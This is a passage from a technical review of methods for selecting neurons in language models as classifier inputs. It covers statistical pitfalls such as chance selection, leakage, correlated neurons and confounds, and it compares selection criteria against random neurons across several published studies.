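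With L1 selection, the penalty λ determines k indirectly. Vankadaru and colleagues treat the number of surviving neurons as an estimate of how many the task needs, though a different λ would give a different estimate. Gao and colleagues search for the λ that maximises the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second term discourages the selection of neurons that the model needs for answering questions in general. Because the size of the set therefore depends partly on the effect of suppressing neurons, it does not show how many neurons are best for prediction alone. The procedure kept between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand, depending on the model.

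The most common alternative is to try several values and keep the one that works best on validation data. Zhou tested sets of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons on 280 images and chose 256 for the emotion fear. Balanced accuracy ranged only from 0.654 to 0.675 across the five sizes. With 280 images, the sampling error of each figure is about 0.03, so there was little reason to prefer 256 neurons to 32.

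## What statistical theory predicts about the chosen neurons

Probability alone explains much of what happens when a criterion picks a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands. The calculations are simplest for idealised neurons, whose values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Real neurons are often skewed and correlated, so the results are benchmarks for judging experiments rather than forecasts.

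### The best of many useless neurons

Suppose that none of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B carries any information about the label, and that all are independent. A neuron's class means will still differ a little in any sample. With n examples per class, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n), or 0.045 for 1,000 examples and 0.2 for 50. A neuron picked in advance would rarely stray beyond two standard errors. Among 348,160 neurons, however, one on average strays beyond z standard errors when

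348,160 × 2(1 − Φ(z)) = 1

which gives z = 4.68. The best useless neuron therefore has a Cohen's d of about 4.68 × √(2/n). That is 0.21 with 1,000 examples per class, for an AUROC of about 0.56, and 0.94 with 50 per class, for an AUROC of about 0.75. The second figure for d rises to about 1 if the standard deviation also has to be estimated from the 100 examples.

The best d depends only weakly on the size of the pool. With only 10,000 neurons, it would still be 0.17 at 1,000 examples per class. Correlations between neurons have roughly the same effect as a smaller pool, so they don't lower it much either. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated independent and strongly correlated noise variables and found that the best chance correlation differed only slightly between the two.

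Correlations between examples are a bigger problem. If the 1,000 questions per class are really 100 facts, each paraphrased ten times in nearly identical words, the effective sample is close to 100 per class, and the highest-scoring useless neuron has a d of about 0.66. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of demographic identity in a language model, accounts for this in its intervention tests by using a sample size of 12, the number of persona pairs, even though each pair answered 20 questions.

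Useless neurons look even better in groups. A simple classifier could add up the values of the 100 best, flipping the sign of those that are lower on positive examples. With 1,000 examples per class, it would classify about 81% of the selection examples correctly, and 50% of new ones. With 50 per class, a sum of the ten best would reach 92% on the selection examples. Fan and colleagues give a real case from genetics, in which L1 selection kept 25 of 47,292 measurements on 90 people. A model refitted on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the quantity it was meant to predict. They argue that this correlation should be compared with the best fit that 25 noise variables could achieve, which is far above zero.

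Whether useless neurons fill the list depends on how many informative neurons outscore them. Suppose that 1,000 neurons have a true d of 0.15. With 1,000 examples per class, about 200 of them would score above the tenth-best useless neuron, so a short list would consist mostly of informative neurons. With 50 examples per class, the expected number falls to 0.3, and nearly the whole list would be useless neurons.

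The usual protection is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses one to look for neurons tied to single concepts. At the 5% level, with 1,000 examples per class, a neuron in the pool of 348,160 would need a measured d of about 0.24 to pass. This threshold filters out noise, but it would also reject about 97% of the neurons with a true d of 0.15, which could be useful together. A permutation test accounts for the correlations between neurons. The researcher shuffles the labels, rescores every neuron, records the highest score and repeats this many times. A neuron passes if its real score exceeds nearly all of these maximum scores. *Readable, Faithful, Used* applied this test to 1,089 candidate locations in its model, and took its headline figures from data not used to choose the location.

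### Choosing neurons on the test data

A useless neuron does no better than guessing on new examples, so an independent test shows that it is useless. The test fails if its examples were also used to choose the neurons. This happens when a researcher scores neurons on the whole dataset, fixes the list and then cross-validates only the classifier, training it on nine tenths of the examples and testing it on the remaining tenth, until each tenth has been tested once. The list of neurons then depends on the labels of the test examples, even though the classifier isn't trained on them.

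Gene-expression researchers met this problem early because they had thousands of genes and only dozens of patients. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, used measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples and shuffled the tumour and normal labels, so that no gene could predict them. They chose genes by repeatedly fitting a linear classifier and dropping the genes with the smallest weights. When they cross-validated only the classifier, the average error over 20 shuffles was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they cross-validated the gene selection as well, the error was between 40% and 45%, as expected with meaningless labels. A calculation for independent noise variables gives roughly similar results, with an apparent error of about 12% for the best eight of 2,000 and almost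 none for the best 128.

The bias was smaller with the real labels, but it still changed the conclusions. A classifier using three genes appeared to have an error of 6.5% on the colon samples and 0% on a set of leukaemia samples, but the corrected estimates were about 15% and 5%.

The remedy is to repeat the selection inside each fold. For every split, the researcher scores all neurons on the training part alone, keeps the best k and fits the classifier before using the test part. Each fold usually selects different neurons, so the resulting accuracy describes the whole procedure rather than any one set of neurons. Any tuning of k also belongs inside the fold. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes a milder leak in studies that rank genes on the training data but choose the number of genes that scores best on the validation data, then report that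 same score.

When Ambroise and McLachlan removed six samples with doubtful labels from the colon study, the selection bias almost disappeared. They did not find this reassuring, because a classifier should do well with any set of genes once all the difficult cases are gone. Gao and colleagues' filter for consistent answers also removes difficult cases, so different sets of neurons may differ less in accuracy than they would on unfiltered questions.

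### L1 selection among correlated neurons

Correlated neurons, like useless ones, can make a list of chosen neurons depend on chance. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, observed that when several variables are highly correlated, L1 selection tends to keep an arbitrary one of them.

When two neurons have identical values on every example, a classifier that gives them weights of 0.8 and 0 makes the same predictions as one with weights of 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.4. The sum of absolute weights is 0.8 each time, so the L1 penalty is also the same, and the best fit is not unique. If the neurons are nearly identical, there is normally a single best fit, but chance variation in the sample determines which neuron gets the weight. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a version of this for linear regression. When two variables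 are equally good, almost noiseless copies of a hidden variable, L1 selection is equally likely to pick either one, and the next variable it picks is usually an unrelated one, even if it is weaker.

Choosing arbitrarily between near-identical neurons does little harm to accuracy, since either one predicts about equally well, but it changes the list of chosen neurons a lot. Suppose the information sits in groups of g interchangeable neurons, and each run of the selection picks one neuron per group at random. Two runs then agree on a fraction 1/g of their choices, and their Jaccard overlap is about 1/(2g − 1), which is 0.33 for pairs and 0.05 for groups of ten. A low overlap is therefore compatible with a real and stable signal. Language models seem to contain many near-substitutes, since Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some other neuron.

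Zou and Hastie's alternative, the elastic net, adds a second penalty on the squares of the weights, λ₂ Σ_j θ_j². For the identical neurons, the squares add up to 0.64 if one neuron takes all the weight and to 0.32 if they share it equally, so equal weights are now the only best fit. For a least-squares fit in which neurons i and j have weights of the same sign, they proved that

|θ_i − θ_j| ≤ ‖y‖₁ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

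where ρ is the correlation between the neurons and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the labels after centring. As ρ approaches 1, the weights must become equal. The elastic net also removes a limit of L1 selection in linear regression, which can never keep more variables than there are examples. The cost is a longer list. Whole groups tend to enter together, which suits a researcher who wants to know where the information is but not one with a small neuron budget.

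Stability selection keeps the L1 penalty but repeats the fit on many random halves of the data (about 100 are enough). Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, keep the variables chosen in at least a fraction π of the runs, typically between 0.6 and 0.9. They tested the method on 4,088 genes measured in 115 samples of a bacterium, after scrambling all but six of the genes. Ordinary L1 selection, tuned by cross-validation, included 14 scrambled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly, and all six did when the method also varied each gene's penalty at random.

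If each run keeps q variables on average out of p, the expected number of false selections V satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 348,160 neurons, 100 kept per run and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.04, so a researcher could expect almost no useless neurons in the final set. But the proof assumes that the selection is no worse than random guessing and that all useless variables are equally likely to be picked. Neurons probably violate the second assumption, because a useless neuron that correlates with a useful one is more likely to be picked than other useless neurons. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids this assumption by bounding the number of selected variables that the basic method would rarely choose, whether or not they are useful.

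Interchangeable neurons cause a different failure because they split the votes. If ten of them each appear in about a tenth of the runs, a threshold of 0.6 rejects them all. Faletto and Bien simulated this with 200 observations, ten close copies of a strong hidden variable, ten weaker but independent variables and 80 noise variables. The copies received fewer votes than many of the weaker variables, and the resulting models mostly predicted worse than those from ordinary L1 selection. To fix this, they count a vote for a cluster whenever a run picks any of its members, then use a weighted average of the members in the classifier.

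Consistent selection does not prove that the selected features are relevant. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* found two criteria for selecting genes that were more stable but less accurate than random selection. Both repeatedly selected genes with low activity and a few extreme values, traits that hardly depended on the labels.

### When random neurons should catch up

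So far the question has been which neurons end up on the list. How much the list matters for accuracy depends on how the information is spread. Suppose k neurons each separate the classes by δ and every pair has a correlation of ρ within the classes. Because the neurons are alike, the best linear classifier adds them up with equal weights. The class means of the sum differ by kδ, and its variance is k + k(k − 1)ρ, so the squared separation is

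S² = kδ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For k = 2, this is the formula used earlier to explain why A and B made a poor pair. With δ = 0.15, a single neuron classifies 53% of examples correctly. If such neurons are independent, 128 of them together classify about 80% correctly, the same as the pair A and C. If they have even a small correlation ρ, S² can never exceed δ²/ρ, however many neurons are used. With ρ = 0.01, S cannot exceed 1.5, which is the separation of neuron A alone.

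| Number of neurons (δ = 0.15) | Accuracy, ρ = 0 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.01 | Accuracy, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 56.8% |
| 128 | 80.2% | 71.3% | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 76.3% | 59.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 77.3% | 59.4% |

The formula also implies that random neurons should do almost as well as selected ones when the budget is large and the information is widespread and redundant. Suppose every neuron is a noisy copy of one internal signal that separates the classes by 1.5. Random neurons are poor copies with δ = 0.15, and a criterion finds better ones with δ = 0.6. The better copies share more of the signal's noise, so their correlation is higher (0.16 instead of 0.01), and both kinds have the same accuracy ceiling of 77.3%. With ten neurons, the selected set reaches about 73% and the random set 59%. With 100 neurons the figures are 77%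 and 70%, and with 1,000 they are 77% and 76%. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports a small gap of this kind for features from sparse autoencoders, with a mean AUROC of 0.775 for selected features and 0.761 for random ones.

The prediction reverses if only a few neurons carry the signal. If only one neuron in 1,000 is informative, a random set of 100 has just a 10% chance of including it. The accuracy of random sets would then stay near chance until the budget was large. Random sets would also remain less accurate than selected sets if the selected neurons carried a second signal that most neurons lack. Comparing the two kinds of set across a range of budgets is therefore more informative than comparing them at a single value of k.

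Neuroscientists have studied the same question in brains. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, pointed out that correlated noise reduces the benefit of pooling many cells. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* measured the effect in the visual cortex of mice, where information about the direction of a moving image grew more slowly than the number of cells. It estimated that tens of thousands of cells, far fewer than the area contains, hold 95% of the information.

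But the ceiling depends on the type of correlation. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity* explains that noise limits the information in a large population only if part of the noise lies along the direction that separates the classes. The formula assumes that all neurons have higher activations on positive examples, so noise that raises them all together looks like a change of class. If half of them instead have lower activations on positive examples, the classifier can subtract one half from the other, which cancels the shared noise. S² then becomes kδ²/(1 − ρ), which grows without limit as k increases. *The Sign Rule and Beyond* finds that correlations can improve a population's coding, worsen it or make little difference. Some feed-forward neurons have higher activations on positive examples and others have lower ones, so their average correlation alone does not determine how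 quickly random sets catch up.

The accuracy ceiling is sensitive to the correlations between neurons, which cannot be derived from theory. Lowering ρ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ceiling in the example from 77.3% to 99.1%. With 2,000 examples, the standard error of one measured correlation is about 0.02, too large to distinguish these two values of ρ using a single pair of neurons. Testing random sets of neurons directly is more reliable than predicting their accuracy from measured correlations.

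### Differences that more data do not remove

Chance differences between the classes shrink as the sample grows, but differences caused by a confound do not. Suppose that questions with false answers are on average half a standard deviation longer, and that a neuron correlates at 0.6 with question length and has no other connection to the label. Its d is then about 0.3 however many examples the researcher collects. With 1,000 examples per class, this is 6.7 standard errors from zero, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction over all 348,160 neurons. The neuron would also pass cross-validation and stability selection.

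*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, though with sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. Candidate features had to separate reasoning text from other text with a d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01. In one test with features ranked by AUROC, a language model helped look for counterexamples to five candidates, and none of the five was a genuine reasoning feature.

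A predictive signal may not depend on anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, reports a sentiment analysis on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% level, and a probe did better than chance in cross-validation. A correction for multiple tests removes the individual correlations. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. It therefore recommends comparing the trained model's result with the result of the same analysis on a copy with randomised weights.

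Researchers can rule out some confounds through their choice of negative examples, but only the confounds they anticipate. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* considers a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to any person will score well. If they are the names of other people, that neuron will score poorly, but one that responds to all political content will still score well.

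## Experiments that compare selection criteria by classifier accuracy

A clean comparison of selection criteria keeps the model, task, neuron budget and downstream classifier fixed, and changes only the rule that picks the neurons. Many published comparisons change two or three of these at once, so a gain in accuracy may come from a stronger classifier or a better layer rather than from the criterion.

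### Budgets of one to eight neurons

The broadest clean comparison is in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. It covers seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 yes-or-no properties of text, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a token is a verb. For every combination of model, property and layer, each criterion picked up to eight feed-forward neurons. The researchers then fitted a new logistic regression to those neurons and measured its F1 score on held-out examples. F1 combines precision, the share of examples marked positive that really are positive, with recall, the share of positive examples that the classifier finds:

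F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores below are averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each.

| Criterion | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
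| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal subset | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |

For a single neuron, the difference of means is the fastest score to compute and does as well as any other. Mutual information takes over a hundred times as long and gives practically the same accuracy. Ranking by L1 weights gives the lowest accuracy of the five criteria at k = 1 and the highest from k = 6 onwards. This fits the earlier example of neurons A, B and C, where ranking by probe weights gave a poor single neuron but a good pair.

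The F-statistic compares the variation between the classes with the variation within them. With two classes, it ranks neurons in the same order as the absolute value of Cohen's d. Its scores are almost identical to those of the plain difference of means, so dividing by the spread had little effect in these models.

The optimal search does not give the highest accuracy at k = 8, despite its guarantee of optimality. It considered only 50 candidate neurons per layer, often hit a one-minute time limit, and optimised the fit to the training data, which can differ from accuracy on new examples.

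A shared filter probably makes the criteria look more alike than they are. The researchers first kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference of means, which is half of a layer in the smallest Pythia model and about 6% of one in the largest. The main advantage of mutual information is that it can detect informative neurons whose class means are equal, but the comparison could not show this because such neurons had little chance of passing the filter. If the random neurons also came from the filtered list, as the description of the procedure implies, they were better than neurons chosen at random from the whole layer.

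No small set works for some tasks, and the averages don't show this either. When the researchers tried to separate true from false completions in CounterFact, small sets did poorly, and accuracy rose until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this large set responded to unexpected words rather than to falsehood. Vankadaru and colleagues also needed large sets to detect false medical answers. Their L1 probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, depending on the model, and reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.85. Gao and colleagues used far fewer neurons to detect hallucinations, but they chose them using questions that the model answered consistently.

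### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers often rank neurons by the weights of a probe and then judge the ranking by the accuracy of the same kind of probe. High accuracy might mean that the neurons are well chosen, or only that the probe can classify well even with mediocre neurons. To distinguish these explanations, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) paired every ranking with more than one probe in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*.

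They studied two multilingual relatives of BERT, M-BERT and XLM-R, and used the 768 dimensions of a layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. The tasks were to predict grammatical attributes of words, such as tense or gender, in nine languages and at three depths in the model. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model. They ranked the dimensions in three ways:

- "Linear" uses the size of the weights in a linear probe.
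- "Gaussian" models the values in each class as a Gaussian distribution and adds one dimension at a time, always the one that most improves the probe when combined with those already chosen.
- "Probeless" uses the differences between class means and needs no probe.

Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst dimensions came first, and added a random order. They tested all seven orders with both the linear probe and the Gaussian probe, using up to 150 dimensions at a time.

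In almost half of the 156 combinations for M-BERT, every proper ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking, whichever probe was used. In the rest, the probe mattered more than the ranking. For some tasks, once enough dimensions were selected, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed dimensions than the linear probe was with its own top choices. For other tasks, the Gaussian probe performed poorly because few of the informative dimensions were close to Gaussian, and the linear probe did better with a random or reversed order than the Gaussian probe did with its own ranking. Comparing only the two complete methods would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the rankings.

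The Gaussian probe did well partly by memorising words. To measure this, Antverg and Belinkov gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the probes to predict it. A probe that learns such labels well can also do well on the real task by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the Gaussian probe was always less selective than the linear one. The Gaussian probe did especially well on part of speech, where many common words, such as "the", always have the same label.

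Comparing rankings fairly requires keeping the probe fixed. With small sets, the linear probe was more accurate on dimensions chosen by the Gaussian method than on those from its own ranking, but this reversed as the sets grew. The Gaussian method tests each candidate together with the dimensions it has already chosen, so it rarely selects duplicates. However, it never reconsiders an early choice, and it undervalues dimensions that are informative but not Gaussian. These faults matter more in larger sets. Ranking by difference of means was usually somewhat less accurate than both, though the dimensions it chose had the largest effect on M-BERT's predictions when Antverg and Belinkov altered them.

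Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They used one classifier for all rankings, a linear probe with no penalty on its weights. The task was to recognise parts of speech from the dimensions of BERT's layers. "Ridge" and "Lasso" rank dimensions by their weights in probes with an L2 and an L1 penalty, respectively. "IoU" takes the words on which a dimension is unusually high and the words that belong to the category, and divides the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one.

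| Ranking | 30 dimensions | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Fan and colleagues regard these accuracies as a poor measure of a ranking, because the classifier may learn the task from almost any dimensions, as the random row suggests, and because a linear classifier favours rankings that come from linear probes. Both objections are sound if the aim is to locate grammatical information in BERT, but they matter much less for building an accurate classifier. Someone who plans to use a linear classifier has reason to prefer the ranking that suits one.

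As an alternative, they scored each of six methods by the average Jaccard overlap between its top dimensions and those of the other methods. The difference of means scored highest (0.269), followed by an elastic-net probe (0.258) and Lasso (0.240). Ridge, the most accurate in the table, came fourth with 0.177. The Gaussian method, which Antverg and Belinkov found best for small sets, came last with 0.086, still above the 0.021 for random choice.

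Agreement between methods is a poor guide to accuracy. Three of the six methods compared are linear probes that differ only in their penalty, so they tend to select the same dimensions. Measuring agreement also puts a method that avoids duplicates at a disadvantage. If ten dimensions carry the same signal, the difference of means selects all ten and overlaps with every method that picks any of them, while a method that keeps only one may not overlap with any other.

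### How much of SPIN's gain comes from selection

Jiao and colleagues tested selected neurons on text classification. Their method, SPIN, uses L1 probes to select neurons from all layers, then trains one classifier on them. The threshold η controls how many neurons it keeps. They applied SPIN to eight models: DistilBERT, RoBERTa, three sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of Flan-T5. The datasets were IMDb, SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) and EDOS (online posts labelled as sexist or not). They compared SPIN with a baseline classifier trained on the model's final-layer state, and kept the model's weights frozen in both cases.

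SPIN beat the baseline in all 24 combinations. On IMDb, accuracy rose from 86.95% to 89.78% with DistilBERT and from 91.86% to 94.92% with GPT2-XL. The largest relative gain, 25%, was on EDOS with the smallest Flan-T5 model, where macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) rose from 59.62 to 74.51.

These comparisons change much more than the selection of neurons. The baseline reads one layer, and in the BERT-type and GPT-2 models it reads a single token, either the special first token or the last one. SPIN reads every layer and can combine all the tokens. Jiao and colleagues searched over 480 settings, combining two kinds of internal value (feed-forward neurons and layer outputs), four ways of pooling tokens, five strengths of the L1 penalty and twelve values of η. The baseline had no such search. The best settings used feed-forward neurons in 22 of the 24 combinations and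 averaged over tokens in 20, so the best setting usually differed from the baseline in layer, type of value and pooling.

Their other experiments help to separate these changes. One replaced the selected neurons with random ones and kept the rest of the method. It used GPT2-XL on the IMDb reviews:

| Neurons per layer | Total neurons | Accuracy, selected | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 93.71% | 69.90% |
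| 5 | 240 | 94.24% | 74.78% |
| 10 | 480 | 94.42% | 82.75% |
| 50 | 2,400 | 94.47% | 87.01% |
| 100 | 4,800 | 94.63% | 90.98% |

For a given number of neurons, selection makes a very large difference to accuracy. The 48 selected neurons do better than 4,800 random ones. They also beat the baseline's 91.86%, which the 4,800 random neurons do not reach. Reading all layers and averaging over tokens is therefore not enough to produce SPIN's gain with 4,800 neurons. The table does not report how much accuracy varies between random sets. This matters most for the random set of 48, which may happen to include or miss a very good neuron.

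Increasing the number of selected neurons from 48 to 4,800 raises accuracy by only 0.92 percentage points. With 25,000 test reviews, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.15 points, so the difference in accuracy between 480 and 2,400 neurons is within sampling error. Jiao and colleagues also varied η from 0.01 to 0.8 in all eight models and found only marginal gains above 0.2. At η = 0.4, where SPIN keeps about 3% of the neurons in each layer, accuracy is close to its maximum.

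A second experiment used selected neurons from one layer at a time. When GPT2-XL ran only as far as layer 32, a single layer reached 94.12% accuracy, compared with 94.91% for all layers up to that point. When the model ran through all 48 layers, a single layer reached 92.41% and all layers together reached 94.92%. Jiao and colleagues describe the single-layer figures as coming from the best layer available, but 92.41% may be the final layer's accuracy. The best of 48 layers should do at least as well as the best of the first 32, apart from small differences between validation and test data.

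One good layer accounts for most of the reported gain. A classifier trained on that layer's selected neurons scores 2.26 points above the baseline, and combining layers adds another 0.80. The 2.26 points reflect the combined effects of depth, pooling, type of value and selection. None of the main comparisons isolates the effect of selection, which would require training a classifier on all the averaged neurons of the same layer.

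Results on fine-tuned models also suggest that the baseline was weak because it relied on the final layer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights for the task, which makes its final state a much better input for a classifier. On IMDb, SPIN gained 2.83 points with the frozen DistilBERT but only 0.08 points (20 of the 25,000 test reviews) with the fine-tuned version. Its gain fell from 4.22 to 0.44 points for GPT2 and from 3.94 to 1.01 points for RoBERTa. SPIN's gains were also smaller on two larger frozen models, where accuracy rose from 94.04% to 95.76% for LLaMA2-7B and from 94.55% to 96.06% for LLaMA2-13B.

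SPIN is good evidence that a very small set of selected neurons can classify text well. It is weaker evidence for its particular selection criterion, because Jiao and colleagues compared that criterion only with random choice. Selecting neurons by difference of means might have produced a set of 48 that works about as well.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In an October 2026 study, Zhou tried four criteria on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles both images and text. Zhou looked for neurons that respond to fear, happiness or sadness in photographs, using 844 images to rank neurons (211 for each emotion and 211 neutral ones) and another 280 to choose how many neurons to select. The criteria selected almost entirely different neurons, and Zhou combined them by averaging the ranks each criterion gave a neuron.

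The overlap is low but still well above chance. Two random sets of 256 from the model's 530,432 neurons would share 0.12 neurons on average, whereas a Jaccard overlap of 0.03 means about 15. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Cohen's d compares fearful images with neutral ones, while the mean-deviation score compares them with the average of all images. Suppose neuron P averages 1 on each of the three emotions and 0 on neutral images, and neuron Q averages 0.6 on fear and 0 on everything else, each with a standard deviation of 1 within every class. Cohen's d ranks P first, with 1 against 0.6 for Q, while the mean deviation ranks Q first, with about 0.44 against 0.23 for P. P responds to emotion in general and Q to fear in particular, so the better choice depends on whether the classifier has to tell fear from neutral scenes or from other emotions.

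Zhou tested only the combined set as input to a classifier, so the study does not show which criterion predicts best or whether averaging the ranks improves on the best single criterion. The results do suggest that the number of neurons selected mattered little. With 32 to 512 neurons, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.636 to 0.689 for happiness and from 0.639 to 0.686 for sadness. These ranges are more than twice as wide as the range for fear, but each figure has a sampling error of about 0.03.

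The combined set was also moderately stable. When Zhou resampled the images 50 times, the fear neurons had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.59 with the original set, and 123 of the 256 appeared in at least 80% of the resamples. The overlap between sets from five different folds of the data was only 0.20. The resampling figure makes the set look more stable because each resample consists entirely of images that also helped to choose the original set.

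Zhao and colleagues tried their correlation score on open-ended tasks, using a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model and a soft prompt of 20 tokens. In one task, GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs that called for either spatial reasoning or metaphor, and the top neuron had visibly different values for the two skills. In another, they used the model's loss on arithmetic questions in place of a label. The ten examples with the lowest values of the selected neuron were all multiplications that one could answer from the last digit alone. Criteria that need class labels could not have found this shortcut, because nobody had labelled it.

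Zhao and colleagues show distributions of neuron values but do not report a classifier's accuracy. Their correlations can be roughly converted to an AUROC for HANS, a set of inference problems designed to expose shortcuts. The ten best neurons on HANS all had correlations of about 0.43 or more with one of three shortcuts. If a third of the examples involve this shortcut and the neuron's values are Gaussian with equal spread in both groups, a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.0 and an AUROC of about 0.76. The AUROC would probably be lower on new examples, because Zhao and colleagues used the same data to calculate the correlations and to choose both the best of 20 prompt positions for each neuron and the best neurons in the model.

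Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, combined a gradient-based score with a statistical filter. They gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences and looked for neurons involved in predicting a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word. For each sentence and layer, they took the 5% of neurons with the highest integrated gradients, then kept the 100 neurons that appeared most often for each part of speech. They used a chi-squared test to remove those that appeared about equally often for all four. They then trained a classifier on new sentences to predict the part of speech from which remaining neurons were among the top contributors.

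Saki Norouzi and colleagues report that this classifier predicts reliably, but its accuracy is not comparable with the others in this section. Their printed formula uses the gradient of the probability of the next word's own category, so computing the classifier's inputs requires the category it is supposed to predict. Using the model's predicted category instead would still make the inputs depend on the model's answer and not only on its state before answering.

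Zhou measured how much such a dependence can inflate accuracy. A probe at the very bottom of the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.661 on four classes when it used activations from the first token of the answer, because the token itself revealed the answer. Its accuracy fell to 0.250, exactly chance, when it used activations from the last token of the prompt instead.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (September 2026) compares probes on selected dimensions with probes on all 9,216 dimensions of BERT's layer outputs at the special first token. L1 selection ran 15 times for each of six text generators, on different splits of 7,500 texts. Between 45 and 62 dimensions appeared in at least 12 runs and were kept. Depending on the generator, probes on these dimensions had an accuracy of 86.5% to 97.2%, against 90.5% to 98.8% for probes on all dimensions. Because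 the 15 runs together covered all the texts, the test examples had some influence on which dimensions were selected. The bias is probably small, given the number of texts and the strength of the signal.

### Where the choice of criterion matters

Three of these studies include randomly chosen sets of neurons, so readers can compare the gap between criteria with the gain over random selection. In the table, a difference of 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 of F1.

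| Study and measure | Budget | Best minus worst criterion | Worst criterion minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, F1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.245 |
| *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, F1 | 8 | 0.020 | 0.131 |
| Fan and colleagues, accuracy | 30 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Fan and colleagues, accuracy | 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Jiao and colleagues, accuracy | 48 | only one tested | 0.238 |
| Jiao and colleagues, accuracy | 4,800 | only one tested | 0.037 |

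With only a few neurons, selecting them by any sensible criterion instead of at random matters far more than which criterion is used. With 100 dimensions in BERT, the two choices make an equal difference to accuracy. A random set of that size does much better than a small one because it covers 13% of a layer, while the criteria remain about as far apart as before. The gap of 0.03 between criteria is larger than it looks, because the error rate is 2% with Ridge and 5% with IoU.

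The differences between criteria are easier to see in the number of neurons each needs to reach a given accuracy. In the Pythia models, five neurons chosen by L1 weights reach the same F1 as eight chosen by the difference of means. In BERT, 30 dimensions chosen by Ridge match 100 chosen by IoU. A better criterion is most useful when the number of neurons has to be small, for instance because a person must inspect each one. Otherwise, using more neurons from a ranking that takes less compute can make up the difference.

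For a single neuron, the difference of means is hard to improve on. From about three neurons upwards, criteria that account for duplicates do better, and Antverg and Belinkov's results favour choosing one neuron at a time for small sets and using probe weights for larger ones. None of these studies directly compares criteria by accuracy for sets of several hundred or several thousand feed-forward neurons. SPIN's flat curve suggests that the differences would be small for an easy task such as classifying film reviews. For false statements, accuracy kept rising up to about 1,000 neurons, so the choice of criterion could still matter for much larger sets.

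## Selected neurons compared with random neurons and with other features

A classifier trained on 300 selected neurons might reach an AUROC of 0.80 because the selection method found useful neurons, or because almost any 300 neurons in that model would do as well. To find out which, a researcher can train the same kind of classifier on 300 randomly drawn neurons and test it on the same held-out examples. Scoring above 0.5, the level of guessing, doesn't show that the selection helped, because random neurons often score much higher than that too.

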